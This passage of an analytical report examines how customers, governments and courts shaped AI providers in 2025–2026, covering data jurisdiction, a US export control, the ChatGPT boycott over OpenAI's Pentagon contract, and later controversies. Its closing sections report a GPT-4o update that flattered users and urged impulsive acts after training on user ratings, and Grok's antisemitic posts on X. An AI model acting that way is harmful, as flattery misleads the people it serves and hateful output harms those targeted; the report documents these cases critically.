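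These decisions cost DeepSeek little, because government staff using its free app bring in no revenue. They matter more as signals to businesses. In the US, a bill to stop federal agencies from buying AI from "foreign adversary" companies had not passed by August 2026. In July 2026, many American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Their customers and engineers use these models, so a broad ban would have hurt the companies too.

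European public bodies have also picked domestic suppliers. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a plan to bring AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP into public administration. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which are to run on French infrastructure.

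Investors seem to expect more of this. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by the Korean company Samsung (Euronews, *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026) describes the money as funding for a "sovereign AI layer", meaning AI services that don't depend on a foreign power.

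Unlike a household, a ministry can write its reasons for choosing a provider into the contract, demand an audit and employ people who understand the results, so it can press for changes as well as switch providers. But it may have aims that its citizens don't share. An army that buys a French model wants a supply it can count on in a war and wants to support a national industry, and neither aim gives Mistral a reason to reduce sycophancy in Le Chat.

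### When Washington switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

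Anthropic called the US order to block foreign access to its top models disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

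European customers learned from the nearly three-week outage that a foreign government could stop the service itself, whatever its power over their data. A Munich company with all its conversations stored in Frankfurt lost Fable 5 when everyone else did. A company running downloaded DeepSeek or Mistral models on its own machines would have kept working through a similar order, because nobody can recall the files.

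It is much harder to say whether customers abroad left as a result. Worldwide figures show no lasting damage. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that visits to Claude had risen by 540 per cent and that the share of new users still active after six months had grown from 25 to 45 per cent.

Growth this fast can hide a loss, though. Claude's web visits grew by 536 per cent in the year to October 2026, or nearly 17 per cent a month if the growth was steady. At that rate, Claude would make up for a sudden 5 per cent drop in visits in about ten days. The totals also combine Americans with everyone else and leave out the business customers who connect their own software to Claude, who probably had the most to lose from an interruption.

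American closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 62 to 23 per cent between January and July 2026, a period that includes the withdrawal. New and cheaper open-weight models also came out during those six months, so the fall isn't conclusive either.

Anthropic could probably estimate from its own records how many foreign customers it lost after the order because of its jurisdiction. It cut off Americans too, so American and foreign customers suffered the same interruption, and any later difference between them would most plausibly reflect foreign customers' fear that it could happen again. Suppose German and American business customers had previously left at equal rates, but 6 per cent of the Germans and 4 per cent of the Americans left in the following three months. The extra two points would be a rough measure of that loss among German businesses.

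Even a large loss of customers would have punished Anthropic for a US government order that the company had objected to and could not lift. Customers who left could have influenced the government only if Anthropic's losses worried US officials.

### Storing data in Europe

Providers have responded to worries about jurisdiction mainly by changing how they store and process data. OpenAI began offering European data storage to business and education customers in February 2025. That September, it announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public bodies that Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, would run on Microsoft technology. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German company and staff who live in the EU.

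These changes in company conduct are real, and customers' concerns about jurisdiction clearly helped cause them, although the companies also had to comply with European privacy law. The changes serve institutions first. At launch, for example, OpenAI's European storage did not cover ordinary subscriptions like the Berlin translator's.

The standard objection is that the CLOUD Act still applies, because it depends on who controls the data rather than where it is stored. If an American prosecutor wanted a German company's ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI stored in Frankfurt, the prosecutor would serve an order on OpenAI in San Francisco. If OpenAI could retrieve the files, it would have to produce them or persuade the court to withdraw the order, even if German law forbade the transfer.

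In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

Chinese law raises the same objection because, as Taboga notes, companies must cooperate with the state wherever their servers are. Moving German users' data to Frankfurt would address part of Kamp's complaint about transfers, but the Chinese authorities could still order DeepSeek to retrieve the data.

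Encryption solves less of the problem for AI than it does for file storage. A company can encrypt a stored document and keep the only key, so the cloud provider has nothing readable to hand over. A language model normally needs unencrypted text to produce an answer. Deleting conversations immediately afterwards, or processing them in hardware the operator can't inspect, reduces the risk, but the provider's nationality still matters.

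An independent European operator gives more protection, because the act depends on who controls the data. If Delos Cloud's staff hold the data and OpenAI has no way to retrieve it, OpenAI can't hand it over when ordered to. But the service would still depend on an American model running on American software, and the US government could try to block updates or new versions.

| Arrangement | Who can demand the conversations | Can a foreign government stop the service? | Does the model's behaviour change? |
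| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American provider, servers in the US | American authorities, and European ones for European users | Yes | No |
| Same provider, servers in Europe | The same authorities | Yes | No |
| American model, independent European operator | European authorities, and American ones if the supplier keeps access | It could stop updates, and perhaps the service | No |
| Chinese open-weight model on the user's own machines | Authorities where the user is | No, except for future versions | Only if someone retrains it |
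| Mistral's service on French servers | European authorities, possibly American ones | Less easily | Yes, because it is a different model |

The table lists "possibly" for Mistral because the CLOUD Act covers any provider under American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the US. Mistral has an office in California. Having its head office in France doesn't rule out an American court order, though the court would find it harder to enforce one against servers and staff in France than against a company in San Francisco.

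European storage is still useful because it can make complying with European law easier, and because some customers may reasonably worry more about careless handling of their data than about American prosecutors. But only the last two arrangements offer a way to change how the assistant answers, and in the fourth the user has to arrange the retraining.

### Better protection or more obedience

Choosing providers by jurisdiction could reward countries that protect customers better. According to Taboga, banks, hospitals and public administrations need suppliers that document how they handle data, submit to audits and accept legal liability. He says foreign governments' powers over data are among the concerns that keep such customers away from some providers. A country whose laws these customers trust gives its companies an advantage, so its government has a commercial reason to keep those laws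 strong. Similarly, regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model enforce the rules because users would otherwise refuse to adopt AI.

The same behaviour supports a less hopeful view, because a company that changes its product to satisfy whoever controls a market will do so whether the government wants privacy or censorship. DeepSeek gave Korea an opt-out, and it also obeys Chinese rules that require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Europeans ask for local data storage as a protection, but it can help a government read its citizens' messages. Russia requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not doing so.

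Governments of many kinds have banned AI services, some to protect users and others to protect themselves from users. Surfshark, which sells tools for getting around such bans, counts 14 bans on ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek in 13 countries.

DeepSeek's record suggests that compliance with privacy rules spreads differently from compliance with censorship. DeepSeek put its Korean privacy commitments in a supplement that costs little and applies only in Korea. The censorship is in the model's parameters, so it reaches even a user in Nairobi who has never dealt with the Chinese government. Training a separate model for each country is expensive, and a provider with one model will tend to build in the demands of the government that could harm it most.

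The same mechanism could spread better model behaviour. If a large public buyer refused any model that cheated on more than 1 per cent of independent test tasks, the developer would have to fix the model itself, and customers in every other country would get the improved version. Taboga recommends independent evaluation of risks in a model's parameters, wherever the model runs. The bans and contracts of 2025 and 2026, however, were mostly about data, security and reliable supply, which a provider can address without retraining its model.

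## The ChatGPT boycott of February and March 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) pressed its AI suppliers to drop restrictions on how it could use their models. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. OpenAI signed a contract, customers deleted its app in protest, and within three days OpenAI had amended the contract. Customer pressure may have caused the amendment, but there were other possible causes, and much of the contract stayed the same.

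### From the ultimatum to the amendment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The company's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree to those terms, according to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

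Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.

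Amodei also said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. The act lets the government compel companies to supply it. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*. Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's position, so some users accused OpenAI of opportunism.

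OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February and added clauses on surveillance on 2 March. Altman wrote that day that the company had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

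The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before these events. Activists started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. About 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions when TechRadar published *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. So people who left in March may have objected to the donations, the contract or both.

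### What the uninstall figures measure

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports the most quoted figure, which comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's level. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls on either day.

She also gives an average of 9 per cent for the previous 30 days, which news sites misread as the share of users lost each day. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* calls it the app's "average daily churn". Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) reports that the uninstall rate is usually 9 per cent and "now sits at 295 per cent". An app that lost 9 per cent of its users every day would have only 6 per cent left after a month, and no app can lose more than 100 per cent of its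 users.

The 9 per cent is apparently the average daily change in the number of uninstalls. Such an average can be positive even when uninstalls haven't grown overall. If uninstalls rise from 100 to 150 one day and return to 100 the next, the changes are +50 and −33 per cent, which average +8 per cent. The figure therefore doesn't mean that uninstalls were growing by 9 per cent a day, which would have multiplied them by 13 in a month.

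Lee's figure for a longer period is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls ran at about three times their average for the previous 30 days. Four days at triple the usual rate add eight days' worth of uninstalls. If 0.2 per cent of users normally delete the app each day (an invented figure), an extra 1.6 per cent would have deleted it because of the protest. Some of them may have kept using the website, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

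ChatGPT's use fell much less than its uninstalls rose. US daily users fell 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday, but use is probably lower at weekends. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2 per cent. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose by another 480 per cent on Monday, to just over 5,000. That total implies about 50 reviews on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday, so Saturday's 775 per cent rise was fewer than 400 extra reviews. Monday's total is more impressive, but writing a review is voice rather than exit, since the reviewer may still be a customer.

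### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants in early March. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, took this to mean 2.5 million people had deleted ChatGPT and switched to another assistant. But the campaign's website says only that they had "taken action", and bases its estimate on signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation*. Someone who shared a post about the boycott and kept using ChatGPT could be included in the total.

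In a comment online by 27 February, a reader of the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* put the count at 1.2 million and noted that visitors to the website could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled a subscription. Nearly half of the claimed 2.5 million therefore joined before the public knew the terms of OpenAI's contract, and most of them probably joined before the contract existed. The claimed total later reached four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* in Tom's Guide.

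ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, as FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes. So 2.5 million people would be about 0.3 per cent of its users. The cost to OpenAI depends on how many of the 2.5 million were paying. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers in February. The table shows the cost under three assumptions, if each lost subscriber paid $20 a month.

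| Assumption | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 2.5 million cancelled a subscription | 2,500,000 | $600 million |
| Participants were as likely to pay as other users, and all who paid cancelled | 139,000 | $33 million |
| Only the 17,000 early pledgers cancelled | 17,000 | $4 million |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly too high, since the campaign doesn't claim that everyone cancelled. The figure in the second could be too low if people who cared enough to join were more likely to be subscribers.

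ChatGPT's share of mobile users fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent before the boycott, though this fall is sometimes used to measure it. The share fell by an average of about two points a month, so a further two-point drop in March would have matched the existing trend.

### Whether the loss lasted

Daniel McCarthy, a marketing scholar at the University of Maryland and one of Cohen's co-authors on the study of AI launches, said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat in the immediate aftermath" while Anthropic's "went way up" (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum*, 2026). He thinks the publicity brought new people to AI assistants in general, which made up for those who left ChatGPT.

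The two companies' sizes explain much of this contrast. According to Lee, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60 per cent, but ChatGPT's loss would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

McCarthy's comment covers only the weeks after the contract. YipitData's email receipts cover a longer period and show that about 80 per cent of established ChatGPT subscribers stayed through the first half of 2026. The card records, which mostly predate the boycott, show a similar rate of 82 per cent. If the boycott had permanently removed an extra 5 per cent of subscribers, as in the table's first row, we would expect about 78 per cent to have stayed.

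This comparison is rough, because the two samples differ and receipts can miss cancellations. YipitData's figure also leaves out people who already paid for both assistants and could most easily drop ChatGPT. But the comparison suggests that few established subscribers left for good. By December OpenAI had more paying customers than ever, though these records can't rule out that it would have had even more without the boycott.

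### Why Claude grew

Claude's US downloads rose by 37 per cent on 27 February and 51 per cent the next day, and revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 and 25 per cent, according to Lee. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports a higher estimate from another analytics firm, Appfigures, which put the rise in downloads on 28 February at 88 per cent.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests are more compatible than critics assumed. That interpretation would be right if people chose Claude because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, but they had other reasons to try it.

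| Possible cause | When it began | Who it could affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Bowl advertisements | 8 February | Mostly Americans |
| Release of Claude 4.6 | February | Users everywhere |
| News of Anthropic's refusal | 26 February | Anyone following the news, whether or not they used ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's contract | 27 February | Mainly ChatGPT users |
| Tool for importing memories | Around the same time | People with history in another assistant |

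Claude was already climbing before the dispute became public. According to Lee, it ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January and 42nd just before the Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude stayed in the top ten after the advertisements. If so, the dispute moved it up only a few places, although the top places take far more downloads to reach. But Lee writes that Claude rose more than 20 places between 22 and 28 February, in which case the dispute could account for much more of the climb. The two writers may be using different charts.

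The release of Claude 4.6 probably wasn't the only cause of the surge. The card records show that a major release normally raises switching from a rival by about a quarter, while Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April. However, many of those customers may never have paid for AI before, and the switching estimate doesn't cover them. Tech Newsday reported that the analytics firm Similarweb also warned that factors other than the defence dispute may have contributed to Claude's downloads.

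The import tool is better seen as strengthening the other causes, since it makes leaving easier for people who already dislike OpenAI but gives nobody a reason to dislike it. The dispute also made Claude famous. Someone who had never heard of it could read about the blacklisting, try the app out of curiosity and like it without having any opinion on military contracts.

The timing of downloads suggests that Anthropic's refusal first attracted users to Claude, and that OpenAI's contract then put some people off ChatGPT. Claude's downloads had already jumped on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI announced its contract only late that day. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14 per cent that Friday, then fell by 13 per cent on Saturday.

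Comparing customers with different politics would be more informative. The new model, the advertising and the import tool reached Democrats and Republicans alike, but objections to a Trump administration contract were probably more common among Democrats. Suppose the share of ChatGPT subscribers who cancel each month rose from 3 to 5 per cent in strongly Democratic areas, and from 3 to 3.5 per cent in strongly Republican ones. The increase would be 1.5 percentage points larger in the Democratic areas, which is a rough estimate of the extra share of subscribers who left for political reasons there. That estimate would combine cancellations over the contract with cancellations over Brockman's donations, unless the researchers also compared the weeks before and after 27 February.

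Comparing countries would help too. Britons could use the new Claude and the import tool, but few would have seen the Super Bowl advertisements. If Claude grew as fast in Britain as in the US, the advertisements can't have mattered much.

An official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that xAI, which makes Grok, had also accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. If users were leaving ChatGPT because of military contracts as such, Grok should have lost users too. Gemini was already available to Pentagon staff, yet its US downloads rose by 9 per cent as the dispute peaked, compared with a usual daily change of 2 per cent. Claude itself was used for intelligence analysis and operational planning. People who moved to Claude were therefore rewarding two limits on military use, or Anthropic's willingness to defend them, rather than a refusal to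 work with the military.

### What the amendment changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the original extracts and the additions, so we can compare them.

| Subject | Text of 28 February | Change on 2 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, subject to existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially acquired data |
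| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded in the extracts | They would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | None |

The most important addition concerns bought data. Under the amended text, the Pentagon can't deliberately use OpenAI's models to track Americans with location records bought from a data broker, even if buying the records is legal. Amodei had warned about this gap on 26 February, and the original extracts didn't close it because they tied their limits on surveillance mainly to what the law allowed.

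The new clauses forbid "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who searched foreigners' messages and also picked up Americans' replies might not breach them. The exclusion of the NSA is not in the quoted clauses, but OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed it.

The amendment did not change the contract's terms on weapons, which require human control only where some other rule already does. OpenAI told users that the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they later change. The published extracts give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the sentence that limits the use of these weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. OpenAI published only the language it considered relevant, so other parts of the contract may fix the date.

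OpenAI mainly defends its Pentagon contract by pointing to safeguards that don't depend on the wording. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. It also says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, and that these safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier agreement.

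The filters could be an advantage because they let OpenAI detect misuse, while a contract only forbids it. But outsiders can't check how well the filters work in a classified system. The argument about weapons is also weaker than it sounds, because a model in the cloud could send instructions to a drone with a data connection. Preventing that would depend on the filters and the staff rather than on where the model runs.

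Amodei, a rival with an interest in criticising OpenAI, called its messaging "safety theater", according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the events of 27 February.

Anthropic has its critics too. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that the company had exaggerated the abilities of AI systems more than anyone, and so had helped persuade the military to use them, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. She thinks that language models make too many mistakes to control or guide any weapon, and that people must check their output closely wherever the military uses them.

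The amendment changes OpenAI's conduct but not its models. The amendment could still serve the public's interest, because even people who never use ChatGPT have good reason not to want the government to track them with it.

### How much credit customers deserve

The timing supports the view that customer pressure led OpenAI to change course. Uninstalls jumped on Saturday, angry reviews multiplied over the weekend, and OpenAI amended the contract on Monday. The company could also learn from the reviews and posts why people were leaving. Three days is too short to measure lost revenue, so any commercial motive must have been fear of future losses.

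OpenAI has not said it acted because of cancellations. It presented the amendment as a way to make its principles "as clear as possible" and said the Pentagon already shared its commitment on surveillance. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Altman's admission that "We shouldn't have rushed". This apology for haste is equally consistent with concern about customers, staff or the company's reputation in Washington.

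Employees may have mattered as much as subscribers. Altman planned an all-staff meeting for 3 March to discuss what to do next. An AI company can replace a subscriber who pays $20 a month more easily than a leading researcher, so a few threatened resignations could outweigh thousands of cancellations. But the meeting was scheduled for the day after the amendment, and the plan to hold it doesn't prove that staff had demanded it.

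Lawmakers had also objected to the government's purchases of personal data, and Amodei mentioned opposition from both parties in Congress before OpenAI signed anything. Their objections could explain why the amendment dealt with purchased data but did not change the weapons clause. So could Amodei's statement, which gave OpenAI's critics a specific fault to point to.

The change also required little of either side. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon gave up something it said it had no plans to do. A demand that the Pentagon give up something it wanted would have tested customers' power much better. The campaign wanted people to quit ChatGPT over the company's politics and military work, but it did not get a reversal on either.

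xAI could provide a useful comparison, since it accepted similar terms without a comparable boycott. If its contract never received the new surveillance clauses, customers would deserve more of the credit for OpenAI's. If it did receive them, the result would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

This evidence suggests that customers helped bring about a quick clarification of one clause, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause.

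### The government's pressure in the other direction

The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and its contract was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI can expect about the same amount in future payments from 333,000 established subscribers, at the $600 each estimated earlier, so a boycott by that many subscribers could cost it as much revenue as losing the contract. But the government could also discourage other companies from dealing with a supplier, while subscribers can only stop paying.

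Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It made this claim during a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to put the loss high. In March, Amodei had assured customers that the designation applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true if cautious firms dropped Claude even though the designation did not require it.

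Consumers may have made up for a substantial part of this. Their subscriptions brought in about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the start of the year. If that income tripled along with the number of paying customers in the card records, it added 40 per cent to the company's total revenue. If the dispute caused a quarter of that growth, refusing added about 10 per cent to total revenue. We don't know the true fraction, so we can't say whether Anthropic gained or lost money overall by keeping its restrictions.

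Anthropic has fought two designations in court, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic's unrelated business, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

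On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the government did not have to show bad intentions. It accepted that Anthropic's motives were probably noble, but reasoned that a supplier that shapes its model's behaviour through training could make the model fail during an operation. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", and the court answered that the Pentagon would still depend on new versions Anthropic trained.

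OpenAI also keeps control of its safety filters, so the majority's concern could apply to it too. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label. A supplier in that position has a strong reason to ignore customers who ask for limits that the Pentagon opposes.

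The Pentagon has meanwhile carried out its threat. It added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By early October it had stopped using Claude, somewhat later than planned because so many of its systems relied on it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report. Its use of OpenAI's tools was growing, and OpenAI's military business was larger seven months after the boycott than before it.

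On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy from OpenAI, but a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms would risk losing only the Pentagon's business.

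## Other AI controversies compared

OpenAI had quickly given in to user complaints before it amended its Pentagon contract. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to ChatGPT because people complained that it flattered them, and in August 2025 it brought back an old model because people complained about losing it. To judge how much customers influenced such reversals, we need to know what users objected to in each controversy, how many left, what the company changed, and who else was pressing it.

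### An update that flattered too much

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Complaints began at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that the chatbot saw potential in one user's joke proposal for a café serving soggy cereal. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

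Customer approval had helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the new signal and some other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

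Before the release, OpenAI had tested several versions of the update on small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the flattering version's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

Usage and complaints therefore gave opposite signals. A company that tracked only whether people came back would have kept the flattering version. OpenAI withdrew it after a weekend of complaints, too soon to have learned much from cancellations. Both signals may have been accurate, since people who complain on social media aren't typical users, and praise may be pleasant for a few days before it becomes tiresome. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too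 much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic had been able to run such tests since 2022. OpenAI also promised to block a release over behavioural faults even if users in trials liked the model. The promise matters for alignment because it requires managers to overrule what customers appear to prefer.

The correction was incomplete, however. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of the updates that Altman said had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Users had forced OpenAI to remove the flattery they found ridiculous, but a milder form remained. This fits the experiments in which people objected to gushing praise but hardly minded uncritical agreement.

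### A model that users wanted back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model agreed with users less readily and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media later found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

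Many users disliked GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit user who wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman announced that subscribers could have GPT-4o back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that he conceded OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued it. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also planned a warmer personality for GPT-5.

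*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions, but it is unclear how many. *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (Ariel, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue was 8 per cent lower in August than in June, while Gemini's rose by 55 per cent and Claude's by 40 per cent. The GPT-5 backlash can't explain all of these changes, because it began a week into August and ChatGPT's revenue had already stopped growing in June. Students on their summer holidays may also have cancelled.

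OpenAI's internal messages from that autumn are better evidence of market pressure. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by year's end. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees who could read the messages. That month OpenAI was already making ChatGPT friendlier by offering users a choice of personalities, and Altman had announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

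Outsiders rarely see such direct evidence that an AI company's managers feared losing users because of how a model behaved. But the model that worried them was the one psychiatrists had judged safer. Warmth is different from uncritical agreement, and a choice of personalities might let OpenAI please people who want a friendly assistant without flattering everyone. Still, a company under pressure to raise daily use has a reason to choose the version people return to most, which in April was the sycophantic one.

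OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite new protests. The company said 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) converts to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the app has 392 million daily users, which would make the figure nearly 400,000. If that larger number of users had all been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $94 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of what 50 million subscribers pay at that price. By then families had filed wrongful-death lawsuits against the company, which gave it a reason to accept such a loss.

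### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, xAI's assistant, answers questions publicly on Elon Musk's social network X as well as in its own app. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler on X and posted that people with Jewish surnames "keep popping up" in extreme activism, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI announced the same day that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Members of Congress complained only after xAI had acted.

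Grok's income rose sharply that week. On 11 July its iPhone app took in $419,000, an increase of 325 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. Daily downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000. Ariel estimates that Grok's monthly mobile revenue grew from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, with increases in every country where it already had revenue.

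xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts, and this could hide a real loss. The figures imply that the iPhone app had been taking about $99,000 a day. If a tenth of those customers had left in disgust, xAI would have lost about $10,000 a day, which nobody would notice beside an increase of $320,000.

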